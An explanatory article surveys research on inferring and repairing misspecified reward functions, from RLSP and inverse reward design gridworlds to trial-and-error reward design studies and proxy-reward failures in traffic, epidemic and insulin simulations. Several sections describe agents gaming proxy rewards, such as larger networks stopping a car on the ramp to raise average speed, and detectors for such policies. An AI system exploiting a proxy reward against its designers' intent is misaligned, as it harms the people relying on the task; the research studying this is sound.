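Suppose Alice has crossed the room four times, each time choosing between two equally long routes, one of which runs over the vase. Only one of the sixteen possible pasts leaves the vase intact. If Alice gives broken vases a weight of 0, all sixteen are equally likely, and the probability of an intact vase is 1/16, or about 0.06. Suppose instead that she loses 3 points when the vase breaks. In a world without chance events, the model makes the probability of each past proportional to the exponential of its return, so the past with the intact vase has a relative probability of 1 and each of the other fifteen has e⁻³, or about 0.05. The probability of an intact vase is then 1/(1 + 15 × 0.05), or 0.57. A robot that began with even odds between these two hypotheses and finds the vase intact should be 90 percent confident that Alice cares about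 it.

After a single crossing, the two probabilities would be 0.50 and 0.95, and the robot's confidence would reach only 66 percent. If neither route went near the vase, it would be intact under both hypotheses, so the robot would learn nothing.

In this example, a bigger penalty always makes the intact vase more probable, so maximising the likelihood alone would increase the penalty's weight without limit. Shah and colleagues therefore add a prior that favours weights close to zero.

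The written reward is still necessary because the inferred one mostly favours leaving things alone. In the dissertation *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah calls this a "status quo bias". If Alice has already arranged the room to her liking, the observed state will look close to ideal, and a robot that followed only the inferred reward would often do nothing.

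### Five small worlds

Shah and colleagues built five gridworlds in which the written reward leaves out part of the true one, and compared four agents. The first, a literal optimizer, follows only the written reward. The second is also penalized for any difference between the current features and those present when it arrived. The third uses relative reachability, which penalizes the loss of options compared with doing nothing, and the fourth uses RLSP. In the main tests, RLSP was also given the earlier state s₋T.

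In the first world, the robot has to reach a purple door, and a vase stands in the way. The second adds a toy train that moves along a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. This tests whether an agent can tell its own effects from things that happen anyway. The third has three apple trees and a basket, which was empty in the earlier state and now holds two apples. The written reward is zero everywhere, so the robot has to work out the task for itself. The fourth world has a train that runs on batteries, and the fifth has a vase far from anywhere Alice would have walked.

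| Agent | Room with vase | Toy train | Apples | Batteries, easy | Batteries, hard | Far-away vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal optimizer | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Deviation penalty | pass | fail | fail | small penalty only | fail | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | small penalty only | fail | pass |
| RLSP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |

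The deviation penalty makes the robot break the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it was. RLSP gives broken trains a negative weight and the train's location no weight, since a preference by Alice about its location would not help explain the state of the room. With the apples, both penalties leave the robot idle, while RLSP infers that apples belong in the basket, so the robot keeps picking them.

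Some of the inferred weights are wrong but harmless here. In the vase room, RLSP gives a small positive weight to standing on carpets, only because most routes to Alice's door cross one. Shah and colleagues designed the worlds to demonstrate the method's properties. They also tuned λ for every agent, so the table compares the agents at their best.

### Using up a battery

In the battery world, the train stops after ten steps without a fresh battery, and nobody restocks the batteries. The earlier state had two and the current state has one. The true reward counts both a running train and being at the purple door. The written reward counts both in the easy version but only the door in the hard version.

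Relative reachability fails in the hard version because, if the robot did nothing, the train would stop and the spare battery would still be there. The robot therefore gets no penalty for letting the train stop, but it would get one for using the battery, since it could never return to a state with an unused one. Lowering the penalty does not help, because the written reward gives the robot no reason to keep the train running. In the easy version the written reward does give it a reason, so the robot keeps the train running if the penalty is low enough.

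RLSP instead uses the evidence that a battery is gone and the train is still running. The most likely explanation is that Alice put the battery in because she wanted the train to run. The robot therefore delivers the second battery and otherwise waits at the purple door. It correctly makes this irreversible change because Alice has already made the same change once.

Alice might also have wanted to get rid of batteries, however. One observation of the room can hardly distinguish the two motives, so RLSP gives some weight to both. In this world, a battery can only be put in the train. If a robot with the same weights could throw batteries away, it would have a reason to do so.

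### The vase that Alice never passed

In the last world, the vase is far from Alice's shortest route but directly on the robot's. In every plausible past, Alice leaves the vase intact whether or not she cares about vases, so RLSP gives it a weight near zero and the robot walks over it. Both penalties protect the vase because neither depends on where Alice went.

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021), the research paper behind Lindner and Shah's article, reran the same worlds and counted the near-zero weight as correct, because the room contains almost no evidence either way. That inference seems right, but the damage comes from the next step, in which the robot treats an unknown weight as zero. A penalty on change is a better default for objects that nobody has had occasion to avoid, though it would bring back the problem with the battery unless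 the robot could tell the two cases apart.

The robot does better here when it is less certain about the earlier state. When Shah and colleagues gave every possible earlier state equal probability instead of specifying the true one, RLSP had to consider pasts in which Alice started at the purple door. Her shortest path from there to the black door would have broken a vase, so the intact vase was evidence about her preferences, and the robot went around it.

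### What the robot has to know beforehand

The same uncertainty made little difference to behaviour in the other four worlds, although it weakened some inferences. In the first room, the penalty on broken vases shrank because Alice had no chance to break one in many of the added pasts. The mistaken weight on carpets fell to about zero.

The robot also needs an estimate of T, how long Alice has been acting. If the estimate is too short, the robot stays unsure of her goal, because almost any goal could explain one or two actions. If it is too long, the robot still learns what to avoid, because a vase that has survived for longer is stronger evidence of care, but the robot becomes worse at learning what to do. Somebody who picked only two apples in 100 steps cannot have wanted apples much. In the battery world, an estimate of 100 steps implies that Alice waited until the 98th to put the battery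 in, and hardly any set of weights explains that delay. In these tests, a wrong estimate at worst made the robot behave as it would have with the written reward alone.

Knowledge of how the world works is harder to do without. A robot that did not know that trains move by themselves would have to attribute the train's position to Alice's wishes. The hand-made list of features matters as much. If the reward could be any function of the state, the best explanation of the room might be a reward of 1 for the room exactly as it is and 0 for every other state, which would not help the robot decide what to do.

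Other limits would remain even if the robot had perfect knowledge of the world. Shah and colleagues note that RLSP would infer no preference for the oxygen in the atmosphere, which everybody wants, because nobody put it there. Lindner and colleagues add the case of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. The method also assumes a single person, while most rooms reflect compromises among several people.

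### Learned models and features

Summing over every possible past is feasible only in tiny worlds, so Lindner and colleagues' successor, Deep RLSP, samples likely pasts. One neural network predicts which action led to the present state, and another predicts the state before that action. By alternating them, the program works backwards from the observed state. It then simulates forwards from the earlier state it reached, using its current guess at the weights, and adjusts the weights until the two simulations agree. For instance, if the current weights imply that Alice wants the vase broken, the forward simulation breaks the vase and the backward one does not, so the weight on broken vases falls. A third network, trained on random behaviour, learns the features to which the weights apply.

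Given the original hand-made features, Deep RLSP behaved exactly as RLSP had in the five gridworlds. Lindner and colleagues did not expect a network to discover features in these worlds, since a door there is just another location. They also tried simply rewarding similarity to the observed state. That agent broke the vase and the train, and it learned that batteries should not be used up.

The larger tests used simulated robot bodies. Deep RLSP had to learn to run from a single snapshot of a running robot, which included the speeds of its joints. It scored 4,591, against 13,236 for an agent trained on the true reward. Rewarding similarity to the snapshot did somewhat better, at 6,466, but failed completely at balancing a pole. Only Deep RLSP came close to copying a robot that balanced on its front leg. The scores are averages of three runs, with a wide spread. None of these tests contained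 an object that the robot could damage, so the evidence about vases and batteries still comes from the gridworlds.

The backward simulation was reliable for only about ten steps before its errors piled up. The method also still required a simulator of the world, because rewards learned with a learned forward model did not carry over to the "real" environment, which was itself a simulation. Lindner and colleagues found that some inferred rewards worked only under light training. When they trained agents harder on the rewards for jumping and balancing, the agents jumped erratically, fell over or did forward flips.

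### Other ways of reading a room

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat the state of a room as a choice that people made, perhaps without thinking about it, among all the states it could be in. Examples include shoes lined up at the entrance and an untrodden carpet beside a paved path. A robot can multiply the probabilities it gets from the room by those from demonstrations, corrections and being switched off. The new formula averages the returns of the possible pasts for each final state and compares those averages, instead of adding up the probabilities of the pasts. In the example of the four crossings, the average is 0 for an intact vase and −3 for a broken one, so the robot is 66 percent confident that Alice cares. This is the same as after one crossing, because the many ways the vase could have broken no longer count as evidence.

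RLSP also assumes that Alice had finished her task. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption and the fixed T, so its program can interpret a snapshot taken partway through a task, such as a word left half-spelled in toy blocks after a fire alarm. The program traces paths backwards from the snapshot, much as graphics software traces light backwards from a camera. It needed about 10 samples per possible goal, where an earlier method had needed over 300,000, and its answers correlated strongly with the judgements of 200 people. However, it was designed to model human intuition, and it picks a single goal from a list rather than learning what the objects along the way are worth.

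Recent work on household robots mostly skips the simulation and relies on what language models have learned about homes. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), a model uses a history of the user's behaviour to pick the relevant preference from a fixed list, which a person still has to write. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025), Ramachandruni and Chernova had 72 people arrange groceries and other household objects on virtual shelves, in fridges and in cabinets. Their program used the same person's earlier arrangements and whatever was already on the shelves to place the remaining objects.

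Using an early version of GPT-4, the program put 59 percent of the objects where the person had. The best method without a language model reached 37 percent, even though, unlike the language model, it had trained on examples from the dataset. But the program does not model how an object came to be where it is. If somebody absent-mindedly leaves a coffee mug in the fridge, the program may infer that mugs belong there.

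## Lava: an object the designer never thought of

The state of a room carries no information about an object that has never been in it. *Inverse Reward Design* describes a robot with this problem. Its designer expects it to cross grass and dirt on the way to a target, and writes a reward function for those terrains. In use, the robot encounters lava. The designer never decided what lava was worth, but the reward function still assigns it a value, and the robot uses that value to plan its route. A penalty on irreversible changes could keep the robot off the lava, but only if the robot already knew what lava would do to it.

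### How lava gets a price

The researchers tested this in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training maps are 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps are 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. In the more realistic versions, the designer wants to assign a reward of 1 to the target, 0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass, but the robot cannot identify terrain directly. It gets 50 sensor readings from each cell, and the typical readings differ between terrains, so the designer needs a rule that turns readings into rewards.

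One option is to collect 1,000 samples of the three known terrains and fit a linear regression, a formula that multiplies each reading by a coefficient and adds up the results. The formula can also calculate a value for lava from its readings, even though the samples included no lava. Suppose one reading is brightness and the target terrain is the brightest of the three. The regression will probably give brightness a positive coefficient, so glowing lava will get a high value.

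The other option is to train a classifier that labels each cell as dirt, grass or target, and assign the three rewards to those labels. The classifier has no other labels, so every lava cell gets one of the three rewards. If the classifier labels even one lava cell as a target, the robot is rewarded for going there.

Two simpler versions give the robot ready-made terrain features. One has a feature for lava, but nothing in training tests its weight. The other has two terrain sensors that always agree during training. On the test map, one sensor registers lava as grass and the other registers it as the target, so the robot's behaviour depends on which sensor the designer happened to rely on.

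### The written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design treats the written reward function as evidence about the true one. A designer tries a reward function in a training world and keeps it if the robot behaves well there. The robot should therefore conclude that the written reward leads to good behaviour in that world, but nothing about situations missing from it.

Write v for the weights the designer wrote and w for the true weights. The method assumes that the designer is more likely to write v the better the resulting behaviour is by the true weights:

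P(v | w) ∝ exp(β · w·φ(v))

Here φ(v) lists how much of each feature the robot is expected to collect in the training world if it follows v, so w·φ(v) is the true return of that behaviour. A higher β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability of each set of true weights:

P(w | v) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ(v)) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before seeing v. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β · w·φ(v′)) over every reward function v′ that the designer could have written. Dividing by Z(w) compares the designer's choice with the alternatives, so the choice gives no information about w if all of them would have led to equally good behaviour.

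Z(w) is hard to compute because the robot has to work out how it would behave under every v′. The researchers tried two approximations. One uses a limited sample of the alternatives. The other uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations, and treats the robot's own training behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it β times.

### Three prices for lava

Suppose an episode lasts ten steps and the robot earns the reward of the cell it is on at each step, so it gains by reaching the target early and staying there. On the training map, it can cross either three cells of grass or three cells of dirt, then spend the other seven steps on the target. With the designer's weights, the grass route earns 6.4 in total and the dirt route earns 7.3, so the robot takes the dirt route.

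The robot can use this to infer whether the designer likes grass. Suppose the true weight on grass is equally likely to be −0.2 or 0.2, and the designer could have written only two reward functions, each leading to a different route. With β = 5, a designer who dislikes grass picks the one for the dirt route with probability 0.99, and a designer who likes grass picks it with probability 0.18. If the robot is given that reward function, it should be 84 percent confident that the designer dislikes grass.

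Suppose the three candidate weights for lava are 1, 0 and −5. Neither route touches lava, so each route's return is the same under all three, and so is Z. If the candidates were equally likely beforehand, they still are.

On the test map, the direct route crosses two cells of dirt and one of lava, which leaves the agent seven steps on the target. A detour crosses five cells of dirt and leaves it five steps on the target.

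| Weight on lava | Return over the lava | Return by the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 7.2 | 5.5 |
| −5 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Average of the three | 5.87 | 5.5 |
| Worst of the three | 2.2 | 5.5 |

A robot that plans with the average weights drives over the lava. This is the same as maximising expected return, so the robot's uncertainty has no effect once it has taken the average. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour. It scores 1.7 points lower than the first robot if lava is worth 0, and 3.3 points higher if lava is worth −5.

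The researchers had the robot sample possible sets of weights and plan against the worst one, chosen either once for the whole route or separately for each step. Choosing at each step is more cautious, because a different set can be the worst each time, and it proved much more reliable. It needs the sample to include, for each terrain, a set of weights that gives that terrain a low reward, while the whole-route version needs a single set that gives every terrain a low reward.

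Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If one action's features all happen to be coded as zero, its return is zero under every candidate reward function, and the robot will choose it unless the alternative is better under all of them. The researchers tried measuring rewards relative to the starting state, which tends to make an unsure robot stay where it is, and relative to the average features of its training behaviour. The second worked best, which they attribute to the test maps resembling the training maps. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

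### Results in Lavaland

The researchers counted how often the robot entered a lava cell. In the version with ready-made features, inverse reward design combined with worst-case planning kept the robot off the lava far more reliably than following the written reward literally. In the version with two sensors, the robot went to the target that both sensors recognised. The researchers had chosen the planner in a preliminary comparison on these same two versions, so the results show the method at its best.

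The approach also worked when the designer had fitted a regression to raw readings, even though no feature represented lava. Many different sets of coefficients would have assigned the correct rewards to the known terrains, and some of them gave lava a very low reward.

Every method did worse with a classifier. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was quite likely to mistake at least one lava cell for a target. Inverse reward design did worse because the designer's reward applied to labels, while the robot had to explain the resulting behaviour with weights on raw readings. It had to find weights that fitted the behaviour and also work out how uncertain they were.

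### The pot of gold

The researchers point out that the robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one. Its caution is a response to unfamiliarity, not danger. If gold replaced the lava in the example above, the gold would have the same three candidate weights, and the robot would take the same detour.

The candidates also have to include a reward close to the true one. If the worst candidate for lava were −0.5 instead of −5, the direct route would return at least 6.7 and the cautious robot would take it. The researchers give the example of a robot that records terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. Probably no weighted sum of three colours gives all four terrains the correct values, so the true reward would not be among the candidates.

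The computation required also limits the method, since its inference involves solving planning problems. Its simple model of the designer allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones, such as always forgetting the same kind of hazard, and the researchers had not tested it on people.

*Expectation Alignment* (2024) questions whether there is a true reward to recover. A designer chooses rewards by imagining what the robot will do, and may be wrong about how the robot's world works. The paper proves that sometimes no single reward function meets the designer's expectations in both the designer's model of the world and the robot's.

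### Asking the designer

One way to make the robot less timid is to let it ask the designer questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of a program that buys flights. Its designer would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight, but forgets to mention the overnight flight. Nothing goes wrong in training, because the best flight available is a $7 daytime nonstop. Plain inverse reward design learns only that this flight was best, not how the others compare.

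In the active method, the designer chooses between a few reward functions, selected to make the answer as informative as possible. In one pair, both reward functions leave out the penalty for layovers, so an agent using one buys a $6 overnight flight and an agent using the other buys an $8 daytime flight. The designer wants neither flight, but the choice between them shows that the designer dislikes flying overnight.

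In simulations, having the designer pick from a small set of reward functions at a time led to better choices in new situations than plain inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Larger sets did better on the first question. The method cannot help with lava, because choices between reward functions in the training world cannot reveal the weight of a feature that never appears there.

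*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* gets around this with a program that asks the designer about new batches of maps as the robot meets them. A simulated designer who knew the true reward answered the questions. In one experiment, every batch introduced new features, and the program reached the best performance after about 40 updates to its beliefs, compared with at most 30 when all features were present from the start. The cautious planner sometimes ignored its goal and stayed in cells it considered safe, a fault known as "blindness to success".

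### More training worlds

Designers usually test a reward function on several maps and adjust it until it works on all of them. Fixing the robot's behaviour on one map often spoils it on another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), designers instead write a separate reward function for each map. A program treats each function as evidence about the same true reward and combines the evidence by multiplying the probabilities.

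Thirty people tried this on gridworlds, and 60 tried it on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a table and a vase. Writing separate rewards took 51.4 percent less time on average. On new maps, it reduced regret, the true return lost compared with the best behaviour, by 69.8 percent. Participants saw the desired route and only had to find weights that produced it, which is easier than deciding what the robot should do.

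The advantage was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With two or all five, the methods did about equally well. Ratner and colleagues also found that designers had more difficulty with maps where few reward functions produce the right route. These maps were more informative, though, because a reward function that works on one is more likely to be close to the true one. Their robot plans using the average of the possible rewards, so it is not especially cautious about lava.

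In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the program proposes the maps. It picks the map on which the designer's next reward function would most reduce the program's uncertainty. In a simplified driving task, a car had to merge into the left lane past other cars and obstacles. The program's proposals improved the reward function faster than random maps or the most crowded ones did. One revealing map was a fairly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward function led to a crash.

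Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution then designed rewards for the same task. On new roads, their cars committed the fewest violations, such as collisions or leaving the track, when the experts used the program's proposals. Some proposed maps led to near misses that none of the seven violation checks would have detected.

When a new map leads the designer to add a feature, the program recalculates what all the earlier reward functions imply with the longer list of features. But it can only propose maps from a pool it already has, so it can't show the designer lava unless a map in that pool contains it. He and Dragan note that if the real world differs drastically from the pool, failures will still come as a surprise.

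### Wrong assumptions about the options

All of these inferences compare what a person chose with what they could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when the robot is wrong about which options the person had. In the paper's example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. A shopper notices only the expensive one in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

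In simulations of four gridworlds with lava and a goal, a robot learned from routes that a simulated person demonstrated. The experiments varied which routes the person could choose from and which ones the robot thought were available. Regret here is the return the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options.

| Was the best route open to the person? | Options the robot assumed | Average regret |
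|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the real ones | 0.04 |
| Yes | All the real ones and more | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some real ones missing, some false ones added | −0.001 |
| No | All the real ones and more | 0.228 |
| No | Some real ones missing, some false ones added | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the wrong assumption often made no difference to the robot's behaviour. The first two rows mirror each other exactly, because swapping the real and assumed options turns one case into the other. Freedman and colleagues proved that if the person would choose the same route from either set of options, and each set is equally likely to be the real one, the expected regret is zero.

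The worst-case regret in the last row was 24.7. In one such example, the person had only two routes, both bad, and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot did not know about the other route and assumed that shorter routes with less lava were available, so it concluded that the person wanted a long trip through as much lava as possible.

A small oversight can also cause harm. In another gridworld, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people tend to when they hear the word "goal", and so had to demonstrate a long route that crossed lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere, and its regret was 0.666.

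Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming too many options, since this makes the worst case less likely. That advice would not have helped with the peanuts, where the robot wrongly assumed an option the shopper had never noticed. The same mistake is possible in inverse reward design. If the designer overlooked lava in a training map and the written reward led the robot across it, the robot would take that reward as evidence that the designer did not mind the robot crossing lava.

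How much such errors matter depends on their form. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a tiny error in the robot's model of a person can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Their proof builds the error around exactly the actions the robot observes, a case they consider unlikely in practice. They also proved that under a smoothness condition, the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Roughly, the condition is that once raising a weight starts to make an option less attractive, raising it further does not make the option more attractive again. In their experiments, many natural human biases met this condition, but a simple navigation problem did not.

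### Repairs and worst cases since 2025

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward and learn a correction to add to it. They object that inverse reward design assumes the written reward already produces nearly optimal behaviour, and that it requires prior probabilities over reward functions, which are hard for people to state. In their method, a person compares the robot's behaviour under the current reward with the behaviour of a reference policy, which may be mediocre. When the written reward ranks a pair wrongly, the method is biased towards lowering the reward of the worse behaviour rather than raising the reward of the better one.

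The method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, although a simulated person made the comparisons. It has no built-in caution about new objects. A person can rate a route through lava as worse only after the robot has taken such a route, at least in simulation.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, return to the worst case. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r across the situations that a reference policy visits. The robot then plans against the worst reward function that fits this description. If it stays within those situations, its improvement over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the true reward, is at least

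r · J − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − J²)

J is the robot's average proxy reward, rescaled so that the reference policy's rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and χ² measures how far the robot's behaviour departs from the reference policy's. With J = 1 and χ² = 2, the robot is guaranteed to gain at least 0.46 if r is 0.9. If r is 0.4, the robot could lose 0.52, and would do better to copy the reference policy.

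In situations that the reference policy never visits, the correlation places no limit on the true reward, so the worst case is arbitrarily bad. The robot therefore has the same reason to avoid lava as in Lavaland, but it doesn't need a list of candidate weights. It does have to estimate which situations are unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues found that an earlier method's policies still entered some unfamiliar situations because the method had trained its estimator too little. Their own policies had better worst-case returns across five test environments, but this score excludes runs that entered unfamiliar situations. They reported the frequency of those runs separately.

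Considering every possible reward can make a robot too cautious. A second version considers only weighted sums of known features, which rules out many implausible worst cases. It did best when the true reward used those features. When the true reward depended on a feature it didn't include, its performance fell, while the unrestricted version's performance hardly changed.

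## Food, water and traffic: the right things with the wrong weights

A designer can list everything that matters and still give those things the wrong weights. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) introduced a gridworld called Hungry-Thirsty that contains only two objects, food in one corner and water in another. The agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. After it drinks, it becomes thirsty again with a probability of 0.1 per step. The designer scores the agent by how many steps it spends without hunger. Drinking adds nothing to that score, but an agent that never drinks will soon be unable to eat.

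### Four numbers

The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so a complete reward function consists of four numbers. The designer's own score corresponds to 1 for each step without hunger and 0 for every other step. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to choose the four numbers, along with a learning algorithm and its settings. One participant chose these:

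| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| Not hungry | 0.5 | 1 |

The numbers look sensible, since the reward rises whenever the agent's condition improves. Suppose, for simplicity, that thirst always returns ten steps after a drink. If the food is three steps from the water, the agent can walk there, eat for seven steps, walk back thirsty and drink. This earns 8.85 over 14 steps, or 0.63 per step. Staying at the water and drinking earns 0.5 per step, so the agent goes to eat. If the food is nine steps away, the round trip takes 20 steps and allows only one meal. It earns 0.28 per step, less than staying does, so the best policy is to remain at the water permanently, even though the agent stays hungry.

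In the four-by-four version of the grid, the walls put food and water between three and nine steps apart. Booth and colleagues found that this participant's reward function worked with food and water in adjacent corners but failed with them in opposite corners. Of the 30 participants, 25 submitted a reward function that was right for the easiest layouts, but only 14 submitted one that was right for the hardest. The other 16, or 53 percent, failed to express the task.

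Most participants (83 percent) had ranked the four conditions by how good they thought each one was. One thought relieving thirst was better than relieving hunger, and gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 for the reverse. The best policy under that reward function is to drink indefinitely. Only 30 percent mentioned that the agent adds up rewards over time, so that a small reward it can collect on every step may be worth more than a large one it has to travel for. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid reward functions. The participants were mostly graduate students and had an hour, but the task was far simpler than most real ones. Any of the available algorithms could have learned from the designer's own score, but 97 percent of the participants added rewards or penalties.

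### Fitting a reward to one learner

In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92 percent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. Designers who work this way risk what Booth and colleagues call overfitting, because they keep whichever reward function does best with one algorithm at one setting, and it may not work as well with others.

To test whether the ranking of reward functions depends on how the agent learns, the researchers trained a simple learner on 5,196 reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty and ranked them by the number of steps the agent spent without hunger. They then changed one setting, such as the learning rate, and ranked them again. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12. They also compared how four algorithms ranked 107 reward functions written by participants, and tau for pairs of algorithms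 ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Agents trained with one reward function averaged about 12,600 of 400,000 steps without hunger when the discount factor was 0.99, and about 94,300 when it was 0.8.

The comparisons between discount factors are hard to interpret because changing the discount factor, unlike changing the learning rate or algorithm, can change which policy is best. Chance differences between runs also push tau towards zero, and each ranking averaged only ten runs per reward function.

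Booth and colleagues also counted 15 of 22 participants (68 percent) as having overfitted their own reward functions. These participants had tried and dropped a reward function that beat their final choice by at least 20,000 steps without hunger in a million, with at least one of three standard algorithms. Some gaps were much larger. One participant abandoned a reward function that averaged 138,092 steps without hunger and submitted one that averaged 1,031 with the same algorithm. Booth and colleagues recommend that practitioners define the reward twice, once to state the task and once as an adjustable aid to learning.

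In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 practitioners to pick the better of two reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty. Each participant received a ranking of 12 sample runs, which stood in for the opinion of an expert on the task. With only this ranking, they picked the better reward function 65 percent of the time. When they also saw a score for how closely each one agreed with the ranking, they were right 93 to 95 percent of the time.

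The score is Kendall's tau again. Suppose a reward function gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one drive in ten then averages 4, which is more than a parked car gets, but a person would probably prefer the parked car. If the person and the reward function agree on the other five of the six possible comparisons, the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The participants chose between finished reward functions, which is easier than writing one. The study also did not count the time an expert would need to produce the ranking.

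Such comparisons can also be used to set the weights directly. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) treats every preference as a constraint and looks for weights that satisfy all of them. In the example with food nine steps from the water, a is the reward when the agent is hungry and thirsty, b is the reward when it is only hungry, and d is the reward when it is neither. The person prefers the round trip to standing at the water, so the weights must satisfy 9a + d > 10b. With the participant's numbers, the left side is 0.55 and the right side is 5, so those weights fail this constraint.

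### Traffic, infections, insulin and a river

The harm a bad reward function does also depends on how well the agent optimizes it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, the first systematic study of that relationship, trained agents of differing capability on nine proxy rewards written for four simulated worlds.

In the traffic world, the agent controls a few of the cars on a highway. In the epidemic world, which is based on data from Austin, Texas, it tightens or relaxes restrictions on social contact. In the third, the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river. In the fourth, it gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes.

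The researchers describe three classes of error. Misweighting errors give the parts of the reward the wrong proportions, ontological errors use a substitute measure, and scope errors cover too small an area. Penalizing acceleration too lightly, and therefore carbon emissions too, is a misweighting error, while rewarding average speed instead of short commuting times is an ontological error.

| World | Proxy reward | Kind of error | Did larger networks lower the true reward? | Was there a sudden shift? |
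|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Charges too little for acceleration | Misweighting | no | no |
| Traffic | Charges too little for changing lanes | Misweighting | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Uses speed in place of commuting time | Ontological | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | yes | yes |
| Epidemic | Charges too little for illness | Misweighting | no | no |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Ontological | yes | yes |
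| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | Misweighting | no | no |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Ontological | no | no |
| Insulin | Uses health risk in place of cost | Ontological | yes | no |

Only one of the four misweightings lowered the true reward as the networks grew, compared with four of the five other errors. This is weak evidence that wrong weights are less harmful than the other errors, because the sample is small and nobody matched the errors for size. The categories also overlap, since a proxy that ignores political cost could be classed as a misweighting that gives it a weight of zero.

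The researchers measured capability mainly by network size, which they varied by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. They also tested three other measures, each in one world. In Riverraid they trained the agent for longer on the proxy that gives too little weight to smooth movement. The true reward rose at first and then fell, even though the same misweighting did no harm when they varied network size. In traffic they let the program control acceleration more finely, which lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward about the same. In the epidemic they gave the agent better information by testing more of the population, and the true reward fell slightly.

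### Sudden shifts

In four of the nine cases, the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size, and the agent's behaviour became qualitatively different. The researchers call this a phase transition. The clearest example is the proxy that rewards average speed. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and the program controls a twentieth that is waiting to join. If it merges and everyone slows to 50 kilometres an hour, the average speed is 50. If it stays on the ramp and the others continue at 60, the average is 57. In the simulations, the smaller networks merged their cars and slowed the traffic slightly. The larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, which raised the average speed but left the passengers stuck.

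In the epidemic, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, before there was much sign of trouble in hospitals. It kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure only because the true reward includes the political damage from restrictions that the public sees no need for. Some health officials might well prefer the larger network's policy.

The insulin case depends even more on the choice of true reward. The true reward is the expected cost to a patient with little money, and the proxy is a medical measure of risk. Larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the risk, but the treatment cost more overall, even though one avoided emergency visit at $1,350 would pay for about 4,200 units of insulin at $0.32 each. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reused this simulator in 2025, they made the patient's health the true reward and cost the proxy.

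In most of the cases, these failures occurred even though the proxy and the true reward had a clear positive correlation, including under the policies that did badly. The correlation was lower after training than at the start, but it was negative only for average speed.

A designer who extrapolates from smaller agents would get no warning of a sudden drop. The researchers therefore tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. Each detector they reported scored below 60 percent on at least one of five tasks, where guessing would score 50. These tests used only 10 to 23 policies for each proxy, which is also weak evidence for exact thresholds.

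Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments confirm that several of these proxies fail. An agent trained on average speed again blocked the ramp, and one trained without political costs kept strict restrictions in place when infections were low. Their study was about repairing rewards, so it did not test whether the failures appear suddenly as networks grow. They did find that longer training on the repaired reward gave the same or better performance in the traffic and epidemic worlds but eventually made the insulin policy worse.

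### Wrong rewards that help

Singh and colleagues built Hungry-Thirsty to show that a reward function can work better when it differs from what the designer wants. They tried 3,240 reward functions on a learner that had 75,000 steps to find the food and water and make use of them. The best one did not simply pay for steps without hunger:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
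| Not hungry | 1 | 0.5 |

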